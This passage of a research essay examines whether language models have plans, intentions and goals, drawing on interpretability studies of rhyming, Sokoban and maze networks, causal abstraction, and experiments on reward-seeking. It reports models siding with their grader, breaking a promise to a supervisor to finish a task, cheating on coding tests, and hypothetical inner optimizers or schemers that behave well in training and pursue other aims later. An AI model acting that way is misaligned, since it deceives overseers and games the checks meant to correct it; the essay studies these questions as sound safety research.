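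Without steering, for example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line led up to its rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word, then having the model complete what was left. Every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance.

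The disagreement depends largely on where the researchers intervened. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The last word sets the sound that the second line has to match, so changing the activations there is a lot like changing the prompt. The second line would adapt even if the model just referred back to that word as it generated each new one, without working out the line in advance.

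Ma and Rui tested the rhyme word and the newline separately. They replaced a model's activations at one position with those from a poem with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line took that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the newline's activations at layer 33 produced the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time. Five attention heads, which carry information from the rhyme word to the newline, accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the newline's activations did almost nothing, although probes could read the coming rhyme there. Those models relied on the rhyme word itself. Since the Llama model is more than twice the size of the Gemma model, size alone doesn't determine whether a model prepares its rhyme at the newline.

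Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no sign of a plan for the rhyme at the newline in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing the newline's entire state at every layer with the state from a poem with a different rhyme produced that poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Adding a feature for a rhyming word at the newline strongly affected the start of the line but not its rhyme. In one set of runs, the word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. One line began "Around the beach" but still ended in the original rhyme. Jacopin argues that these results limit how far the finding about Claude generalises but do not refute it.

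Some models therefore write towards a prepared ending on some tasks. It is unclear how common this is in the strongest current systems, because Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and the open models in these studies are far weaker than today's best.

### Plans on a game board

Many different second lines would complete a couplet, so it is hard to call a model's plan for that line mistaken. Researchers can check a plan more easily in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

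In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban from rewards alone, with no built-in method for looking ahead. The network's memory has the same grid layout as the board. For each square, the researchers trained probes to read whether the player would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. When they drew these results on the board, the readings formed routes that they could compare with the network's later moves.

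The routes also grew as the network computed, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network revised routes that would not work. The decoded plans became more accurate if the network had extra time before its first move. Bush and colleagues altered plans by adding the probes' directions to the network's memory at chosen squares, marking out a longer route than the network would otherwise have taken. The network often followed the new route, which shows that it uses these representations to choose its moves.

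Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a network of the same type to find out how it extends a route. Parts of the memory that they call path channels each stand for one direction. High activation at a square means that the network will push a box from that square in that direction. For pushes to the right, a simplified version of the rule is

new *r*(*x* + 1, *y*) = old *r*(*x* + 1, *y*) + *k* · *r*(*x*, *y*),

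where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the activation for pushing a box right from column *x* in row *y*, and *k* is a positive weight. A box pushed right from column *x* arrives in column *x* + 1, so the weights contain information about what a push does. Other weights extend routes backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which allows another route to take over.

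The network keeps or drops a route depending on whether it would work on the board, which is closer to comparing alternatives than anything in the couplet experiments. The comparison is still limited, since a network could abandon blocked routes without ranking the others. The network is also small and plays only one game, and its memory is unusually easy to read because it matches the board. No one has found a similar procedure in a language model writing a poem.

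### Five conditions for an intention

A plan that someone has adopted is an intention, and the most influential account of intentions comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) explains how Bratman distinguishes intentions from strong desires. A person weighs desires against one another, but an intention settles what they will do, resists reconsideration and limits what else they can plan. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized this account. In their version, an agent keeps a goal until it believes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

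Iwan Williams's "Intention-like representations in language models?" (2025) applies Bratman's account to language models and considers two candidates for an intention. One is an output feature, such as the one for "rabbit", which directly affects how likely the model is to write a particular word. The other is a function vector, which represents a task. For example, if a prompt contains a few pairs of opposites, certain attention heads produce outputs that cause the model to continue with opposites. Researchers average each head's output over many such prompts, then add the averages together to get the vector.

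Friedman and Duede describe the five conditions that Williams used and how the candidates did:

| Condition | What it requires | Williams's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Directing action | The state has the function of making the world match its content | Plausibly met |
| Distant content | It can concern something well in the future | Met for at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstract content | Different outcomes could satisfy it | Met |
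| Commitment | It ends deliberation, stays fairly stable and fits with other intentions | Doubtful |
| A place among other plans | It shapes and limits further planning | Met only in part |

When Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" feature after a line of poetry about rain, the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature seems to stand for a kind of animal and not just a word. In the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams calls the overall result mixed because the representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

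### The rhyme the model did not choose

Williams doubts that Claude has committed to one rhyme, because the rhyme it does not choose still affects the line. Claude tends to write a line that would suit either "rabbit" or "habit", whereas one might expect "habit" to stop mattering if Claude had settled on "rabbit".

Friedman and Duede reply that people also have fallback plans, citing the philosopher Sarah Paul's work on "Plan B" reasoning. Someone planning a picnic may choose a park with a café nearby in case it rains. The fallback affects how they carry out the original plan, but they have still decided to have a picnic.

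The reply shows that lingering influence does not imply a lack of commitment. It does not show that the model is committed, because an undecided person also keeps several options open. But someone with a fallback turns to it if the original plan runs into trouble, while someone undecided may go either way for a slight reason or none.

The way a transformer works makes the lingering influence even harder to interpret. At later tokens, the model can still draw on the keys and values stored at the newline, so "rabbit" and "habit" both remain available for the rest of the line, whichever word it eventually writes. Their availability therefore doesn't show whether the model is undecided or has committed to "rabbit". Evidence of a commitment would have to come from how the model uses the two words at later tokens.

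A researcher could test whether the model has settled on a rhyme by interfering partway through the line. After "His hunger was", they could insert a word that makes "rabbit" slightly less natural, or they could block "rabbit" entirely. If the model has settled on "rabbit", with "habit" as a fallback, it should still write "rabbit" after the awkward word and switch only when "rabbit" is blocked. If it has not settled, it should become more likely to write "habit" as soon as the wording favours it.

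Researchers have also looked for commitment in models' written reasoning. In maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the move that gpt-oss-20b favoured changed six times on average before it settled, typically around the middle of the reasoning. Up to that point, 68 per cent of the model's sentences described the maze, compared with 29 per cent afterwards, which looks like the end of deliberation. But the researchers identified the point retrospectively, as the last change of preference, so it shows only that the choice stayed the same, not that the model would have kept it if given a reason to change. Inserting a sentence that recommended another move often changed the choice.

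### Plans without commitment

People can call a plan tentative without contradicting themselves. It makes much less sense to say "I intend to go to Leeds, but I haven't decided whether to". A system can therefore have a plan in the ordinary sense without the commitment that Bratman's concept of intention requires. Having a plan does require more than information about the future, because otherwise a model that recites even numbers would have one.

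It is most reasonable to say that a system has a plan when a represented outcome shapes the steps towards it. By that standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a plan to end its line with "rabbit", and the Sokoban network has plans for its boxes. Gemma-2-2B had no plan for "habit", and Llama-3.1-70B had none at the newline, even though a probe could read the rhyme there. Researchers should then separate the abilities they call "planning". Preparing information is a weaker ability that need not involve a plan, while comparing options and sticking to one are stronger abilities that need their own evidence. "Intention" should still require commitment, and nobody has yet shown that a language model's internal plan meets that condition.

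The distinction matters when monitoring a model for misconduct. An auditor might find that a model represents deleting a log file several steps before it does so, and that this representation shapes the steps in between. The auditor can then say that the model is working towards the deletion, and may be able to stop it by blocking that command. But if the model is also committed to the deletion, it will look for another way to delete the file. To find out whether it is committed, the auditor would have to block the command in a safe copy of the system and see what the model does next.

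## Whether goals are components or descriptions of behaviour

A satnav literally has a goal. If the driver enters Leeds, the device works out a route there, and if the driver enters York instead, the same software works out a different route. A river also reliably reaches the sea and flows round obstacles on the way, but no part of the river represents the sea. When people say that a language model wants to help, they could be describing a system like either of these.

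If a model's goal is a component, like the destination stored in a satnav, safety researchers might be able to find it, read it and replace it. If the goal is only a description of the model's behaviour, they have to study how the model behaves in many situations and reshape that behaviour.

### Goal slots and inner optimizers

In a 2023 report on whether AI systems might scheme, Joe Carlsmith noted that some writers talk as though a model had a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine". On this view, the engine would pursue a new goal placed in the slot as smoothly as the old one.

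A related idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". In symbols,

chosen plan = the *x* in *X* with the highest *f*(*x*),

where *X* is the set of options and *f* is the objective. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might turn a network into an optimizer with an *f* of its own, different from the one its developers had in mind. Such a network is often called an inner optimizer. It could behave well throughout training and pursue something else afterwards.

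An inner optimizer can represent its goal explicitly without the goal being a separable component. Its search might rely on shortcuts that work for only one objective, in which case replacing that objective would make the rest of the optimizer useless.

### The case against goal realism

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject what they call goal realism, the view that a model's goal comes first and its behaviour follows from it. They were answering the argument that training will probably produce schemers, because far more possible goals would lead a model to scheme than not. That argument is more plausible if goal realism is true. Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism, on which talk of goals only sorts behaviour into patterns. On this view, a model learns many heuristics, each triggered by certain contexts, and people may or may not find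 it useful to sum these up as a goal.

One of Belrose and Pope's arguments, which draws on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is that separable goals are inefficient. An engine that could pursue any goal would have to store information its current goal doesn't require, and it couldn't use shortcuts that suit only that goal. A satnav needs a map of the whole country, but a bus driver who always drives the same route doesn't. Since training rewards success on the training tasks, they expect it to produce something more like the bus driver.

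That depends on how varied the tasks are. A driver who had to learn thousands of routes would do better with a map. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggested in 2019 that search handles varied situations better than a long list of special rules and takes less space to encode. Millidge's trade-off predicts specialised machinery after narrow training, but it could favour more general machinery, perhaps with separable goals, after broad training.

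### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit inner objective may be a poor guide to what a system does. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes *N* plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system is an optimizer by the 2019 definition, but they argue that "minimise lawsuits" is not necessarily a good description of its goal.

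When *N* is small, the language model's habits largely determine the result. If it proposes a certain kind of plan with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of the *N* plans is of that kind is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

Suppose one in a million proposed plans involved blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. With *N* = 100, such a plan would reach the classifier only about 0.01 per cent of the time. The system would nearly always choose an ordinary surgical plan that looked a little safer than the others.

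When *N* is very large, strange plans do turn up. Belrose and Pope expect the highest-scoring plan to exploit the classifier's mistakes, for example by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than to involve blackmail or hacking. The classifier learned from past hospital plans, so a plan scores higher by mentioning more cleaning and checking than by mentioning blackmail.

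The example is a good warning against reading a system's goal off the label on one of its parts, but it is less convincing as an argument that the part is irrelevant. If someone replaced the lawsuit classifier with one that estimated cost, the same planner would choose low-cost plans, so the classifier has a role very like a goal's. Endless cleaning is also a very effective way to get a low score. The system does pursue low scores, and the mistake was to assume that low scores meant few lawsuits.

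### Whether behaviour comes first

Belrose and Pope think behaviour is more basic than goals because a system's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. But turning a thermostat from 20 to 22 degrees also changes what it would do in some possible room, and the setting still explains why the heating comes on. They concede in a note that a reductionist might reduce goals to brain states without going through behaviour. Physicists reduced temperature to the motion of molecules rather than to thermometer readings. Someone can likewise believe that a goal is just a physical mechanism and still regard it as an internal cause of behaviour.

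Belrose and Pope's other argument concerns what a goal is about. Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where the dots are usually flies, both aims get the frog the same food, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor concluded that the theory of natural selection was flawed. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, conclude instead that the frog has no goal specific enough to distinguish flies from dots.

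Experimenters can often separate two candidate goals, though. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this. The experiments could therefore establish whether the agent was after the coin or the right-hand end, but only as precisely as the tests allowed.

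Much of the dispute is empirical. Researchers can find out whether training produces goals as separable internal components, and whether an internal objective predicts what a system does in new situations. Experiments will not settle whether a stable pattern of behaviour without such a component counts as a goal, because that depends on the theory of mind one accepts. An interpretationist such as Dennett would say that the pattern does count.

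### A target inside a maze network

In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues looked for a goal inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

The researchers found 11 channels in the middle of the network that tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. Raising the activation at a chosen spot often drew the mouse towards that spot, even though it held no cheese. The rest of the network then found a route there, much as a satnav does when given a new destination.

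The researchers had only partial control over the network's behaviour. The network had several representations of the cheese, so changing one channel left others in place, and the network still tended to head for the corner. The results are good evidence that the network represents a target and that this representation helps cause its behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that a single component holds the network's goal, because the network had more than one goal and the researchers' changes affected only one of them.

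### Changing what a model believes about its grader

With language models, researchers have made more progress by changing beliefs than by changing goals. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often a program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it learned.

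Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, try to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Telling a model what the grader rewards is an unreliable way to test for this, because the model may recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

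They therefore implanted beliefs by training models on invented documents, the method that worked best in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. One copy of a model read that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. Another copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

gap = logit(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate of double quotes when leadership prefers them).

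A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe two authorities that disagreed, because models otherwise assumed that they agreed. For example, when one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership favoured that style too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please different authorities: the grader, users or leadership. The gaps usually pointed to the one each version was trained to please, except for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

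They then tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, the documents described a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking that promise.

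| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents. The large difference therefore came from the new belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep the promise.

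This is strong evidence for a goal in one everyday sense. Jay's wish to avoid Sally explains why Jay changes plans on hearing where she is going, and a tendency to please the grader similarly explains why the model changes its code when it learns about the grader. Documents about quotation marks would not change a narrow habit, such as always editing the test files. But the experiment changed the model's beliefs and observed its behaviour, so it does not show whether one component or many produce the tendency, and a goal reductionist can accept every result.

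The tendency also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on the open model Olmo 3 and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the documents may not have worked well. Their evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run.

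Some evidence from activations points to an internal cause of behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering the activations away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using that representation. But the representation is closer to a belief about the grader than to a desire for its approval, since a model could keep track of a grader without wanting to please it, as a burglar does with the police.

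### Why training might spread such a goal

*Physics of RL*, a theoretical post about reinforcement learning, offers one explanation. *Physics of RL* compares attempts in which a model reasons about what will earn reward with attempts in which it relies on skills specific to the task. Its equations resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology,

rate of change of *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *l*),

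where *p* is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, *r* is the average reward they earn and *l* is the average for the rest. If reasoning about reward pays better, it spreads.

Variety in training matters because some skills transfer between tasks better than others. Learning the quirks of one programming exercise may help little with the next, while learning to work out what a grader checks could help with all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough. This result assumes reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, which real reasoning may not fit.

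Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers verified it on real models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

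This is the opposite side of Millidge's trade-off. Specialised habits are efficient when a model has few tasks to learn, but a strategy that carries over to new tasks becomes more valuable as the tasks multiply. Pleasing the grader also resembles a goal slot in its flexibility, because the strategy stays the same while what the grader wants changes from task to task. Still, a strategy can be general without being a separate component, and these models of training include no test for one.

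### Scoring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how far a system pursues a goal without looking inside it. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a score based on how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its choices. For a single decision among *n* options it is

score = the maximum over *β* of E[log₂ *p*(*a*) − log₂(1/*n*)], where *p*(*a*) ∝ exp(*βU*(*a*)).

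*U* measures how well each option serves the proposed goal, and *β* says how reliably an imagined agent picks the better ones. The score compares this agent's predictions with those of random guessing. Suppose a mouse reaches a fork with cheese on the left. If it goes left 90 per cent of the time, the best-fitting agent does too, and the score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53.

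A mouse that always goes left scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. They begin with odd cases, such as a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every path is equally good because nothing the mouse does affects its chances. MacDermott and colleagues had shown that the score is then zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. They consider this an easily fixed technical problem.

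A low score might also reflect lack of ability rather than lack of effort. To separate the two, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured what each model could do on simple parts of a task, then estimated how well it could do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. They ranked models by how close they came to that level. The ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something about the models and not only about the tasks. Telling models to "really go for it", or that their answers did not matter, had only a moderate effect.

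Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection is that goals can be specified ever more finely. A mouse that always heads for the cheese may want cheese, that particular piece of cheese, or something yellow. If these goals lead to the same choice at every fork, they get the same score. Researchers can tell some of them apart by adding a yellow toy to the maze, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin, but they can never rule out every more finely specified alternative.

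The calculations also become unmanageable when agents respond to one another. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The other mouse may be making similar judgements. Methods that represent this reasoning need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not solve the problem, because systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. But separate training is enough to make the weights differ, as with Networks A and B. The result also doesn't show what a probe could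 find in the activations of a single network, and sorting data points is a poor example of pursuing a goal.

Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in the brains of mice that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. Such an animal could reach a goal reliably without representing the goal itself. A researcher who searched only for a representation of the goal would miss what was guiding the animal.

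Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. That seems right, but it does not make the score arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on what it is measured against, but a speedometer can still be right or wrong about the car's speed relative to the road. Similarly, the score has a definite value once researchers have chosen the goal and the model of the situation. However, they cannot get a complete list of a system's goals from it.

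### Whether having a goal means having a desire

People usually want what they pursue, but philosophers disagree about what wanting involves. On action-based theories, to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. The o3 experiment is close to a direct test of this, because changing the belief changed the action. On pleasure-based theories, desiring something involves being disposed to enjoy getting it, and none of these experiments provides evidence of that.

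Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) argues that to desire something is to represent it in a way that makes the brain's reward system treat it as a reward, which then shapes future behaviour through learning. Reinforcement learning also uses rewards to shape behaviour, but the grader, the program that computes the reward, is normally outside the model, and the weights stop changing when training ends. A trained model might therefore pursue the grader's approval only because of tendencies that past rewards left behind. On Schroeder's theory, it would have a goal without the corresponding desire.

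Philosophers also distinguish wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means. A model might value the grader's approval in itself, or seek it to avoid being retrained and so protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both, because the two look alike while the model believes the grader is watching. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* draws finer distinctions, for example between a model that seeks reward over a whole training episode and one that seeks the return on a single action. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the common view that o3 simply seeks reward on the episode and concludes, "we can't tell what it is".

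These possibilities predict different behaviour once the grader no longer has power over the model. A model that sought approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep seeking it. Testing this requires the model to believe that nobody is grading it, which is hard to arrange if the model repeatedly considers whether it is being tested.

### Goals that hold only in some contexts

Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, but rely on rough rules about what satisfies users in ordinary conversation. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and do not claim that o3 wants to please graders everywhere. The maze network similarly pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

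This does not require revising the concept of a goal. A barrister tries to win in court but doesn't try to win every argument at dinner. A parent may try to beat a colleague at chess but try to lose to a child. People readily say that someone wants to win at work without expecting to find a single wish to win that operates at all times.

In people, though, some further concern usually connects the different goals. The parent loses to the child and beats the colleague because both make for an enjoyable game, and could say so. Nobody has shown that anything similar connects a language model's behaviour in coding tasks with its behaviour in conversation. Different triggers or personas might bring out different tendencies. If so, "the model's goal" does not refer to any single thing, and people should specify the situations in which the model pursues a goal when they name it.

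The everyday concept of a goal also doesn't require a separate component that stores the goal. People ascribed goals to one another long before anyone had a view about how brains store them. The maze experiment supports treating goals as represented targets, while the o3 experiment and the formal scores support treating them as stable patterns in what a system does. Both are ordinary uses of the word. A researcher can monitor or edit a represented target, but can use a pattern only to predict behaviour in situations like those already tested. A model that sides with users in conversation therefore still needs separate testing on code.

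## Whether the same mechanism supports more than one reading

A finding can force people to revise a concept only if it describes the network correctly, and researchers have shown that incompatible descriptions can fit the same network. Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude as getting from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. If someone found a different description, with no step for Texas, that fitted every experiment equally well, the circuit would no longer be good evidence that the model had used a belief about Texas.

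### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers can test such descriptions with causal abstraction, a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Take a network that computes XOR, which means it has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if at least one is but not both. Another checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

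| A | B | Either | Both | A only | B only | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms are right on every input, so the network's answers can't show which of them it uses, if it uses either. Causal abstraction adds interventions. An algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always give matching results:

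*τ*(network's state after intervention *i*) = algorithm's state after intervention *ω*(*i*).

Here *τ* maps the network's states to the algorithm's, and *ω* maps interventions on one to interventions on the other. In practice, researchers usually intervene by copying activations from a run on a different input, then report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Suppose the network has two hidden neurons,

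*h*₁ = A + B and *h*₂ = max(0, A + B − 1),

and outputs 1 if *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ is greater than ½. We can read *h*₁ > 0 as "either" and *h*₂ > 0 as "both". When both inputs are 1, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 1, so the output is 0. If we copy in the value of *h*₂ from the input (0, 1), which is 0, the output becomes 1. The "either but not both" algorithm predicts this, since "either" is still true and "both" is now false. Every other swap between inputs matches too. The rival algorithm fails, because both neurons have the same values for (0, 1) as for (1, 0) and so cannot represent "A only". Interventions can therefore sometimes decide between algorithms that behaviour cannot separate.

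### Many descriptions of one small network

Slightly larger networks can support many readings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 descriptions in all.

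They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that matched them under interventions. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

XOR has only four distinct inputs, so a wrong description has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues found fewer descriptions when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, though the number no longer clearly fell after four gates. But when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000.

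Some of these descriptions differ only in where they locate the algorithm, while others differ in the algorithm itself. Disagreement about location does little harm to everyday talk of belief if, as Egan argued, a belief doesn't need its own location. Disagreement about the algorithm matters more because it concerns which intermediate judgements the system makes.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) listed every circuit within small groups of neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters. Nobody can yet do this for a whole model. Yavuz used questions that need an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* that goes through Simba to reach the answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, in this example Simba.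 In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer.

Yavuz also found 12 neurons in a smaller model that only seemed to store facts about capital cities. Setting them to zero made the model 27 per cent less decisive about capitals, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But overwriting the 12 neurons with their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because their activity hardly varied from one question to the next. The model depended on the neurons' activity, but there was no evidence that this activity encoded facts about any particular capital.

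Different circuits may still amount to one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that reasonable differences in how researchers run the analysis lead to different circuits, and that its circuits were not interchangeable. Choosing between interchangeable circuits hardly affects what we should say about a model's beliefs, but when circuits are not interchangeable, a claim about belief may depend on the analyst's settings.

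### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If researchers may use any mapping between activations and the steps of an algorithm, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm. Each input then produces a distinct pattern of activations, and a complex enough mapping can assign to each pattern whatever values the algorithm requires.

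Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem, to networks that could not do the task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". They tested an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. Using a second neural network as the mapping, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights.

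*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of how such a match can arise. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm works out *S*₁, whether the first pair matches, and *S*₂, whether the second does, and answers yes if *S*₁ = *S*₂. Another system could work out the answer *Y* in a single step, and also record *S*₁ but never use it.

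Suppose only the first pair matches, so that *S*₁ = 1, *S*₂ = 0 and *Y* = 0, meaning "no". In the natural algorithm, changing *S*₁ to 0 turns the answer into "yes". In the other system, changing the record of *S*₁ does not affect the answer. A researcher can still produce a match by defining *S*₂ in that system as "whether the record of *S*₁ equals *Y*", which always gives the right value. To change *S*₁ to 0 while keeping *S*₂ at 0, the researcher must change the record to 0 and also change *Y* to 1. The answer becomes "yes", as it does in the natural algorithm, but only because the researcher changed it directly.

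Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an argument about computers that Hilary Putnam made in 1988. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract computer that moves between a fixed number of states. His method was to relabel the system's physical states afterwards so that they follow the computer's sequence. If a wall can run any program, saying that a brain runs one explains nothing. Philosophers such as David Chalmers answered that the parts of a system must also affect one another as the parts of the computation do. Sutter and colleagues' result is stronger than Putnam's because it meets a causal requirement of this kind. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even contrived matches as implementations in a minimal sense, but they deny that every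 true claim of implementation explains much.

### Which units to use

Researchers often restrict the possible descriptions by agreeing on units, usually the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features form a canonical set, one that is unique and complete and whose features can't be split into smaller ones.

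"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same activations, mostly from the small model GPT-2. Adding some features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved its reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller set had left something out. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that was missing from one with 768. Features in the larger sets could also be broken down further. A second autoencoder, trained on the features themselves, split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German.

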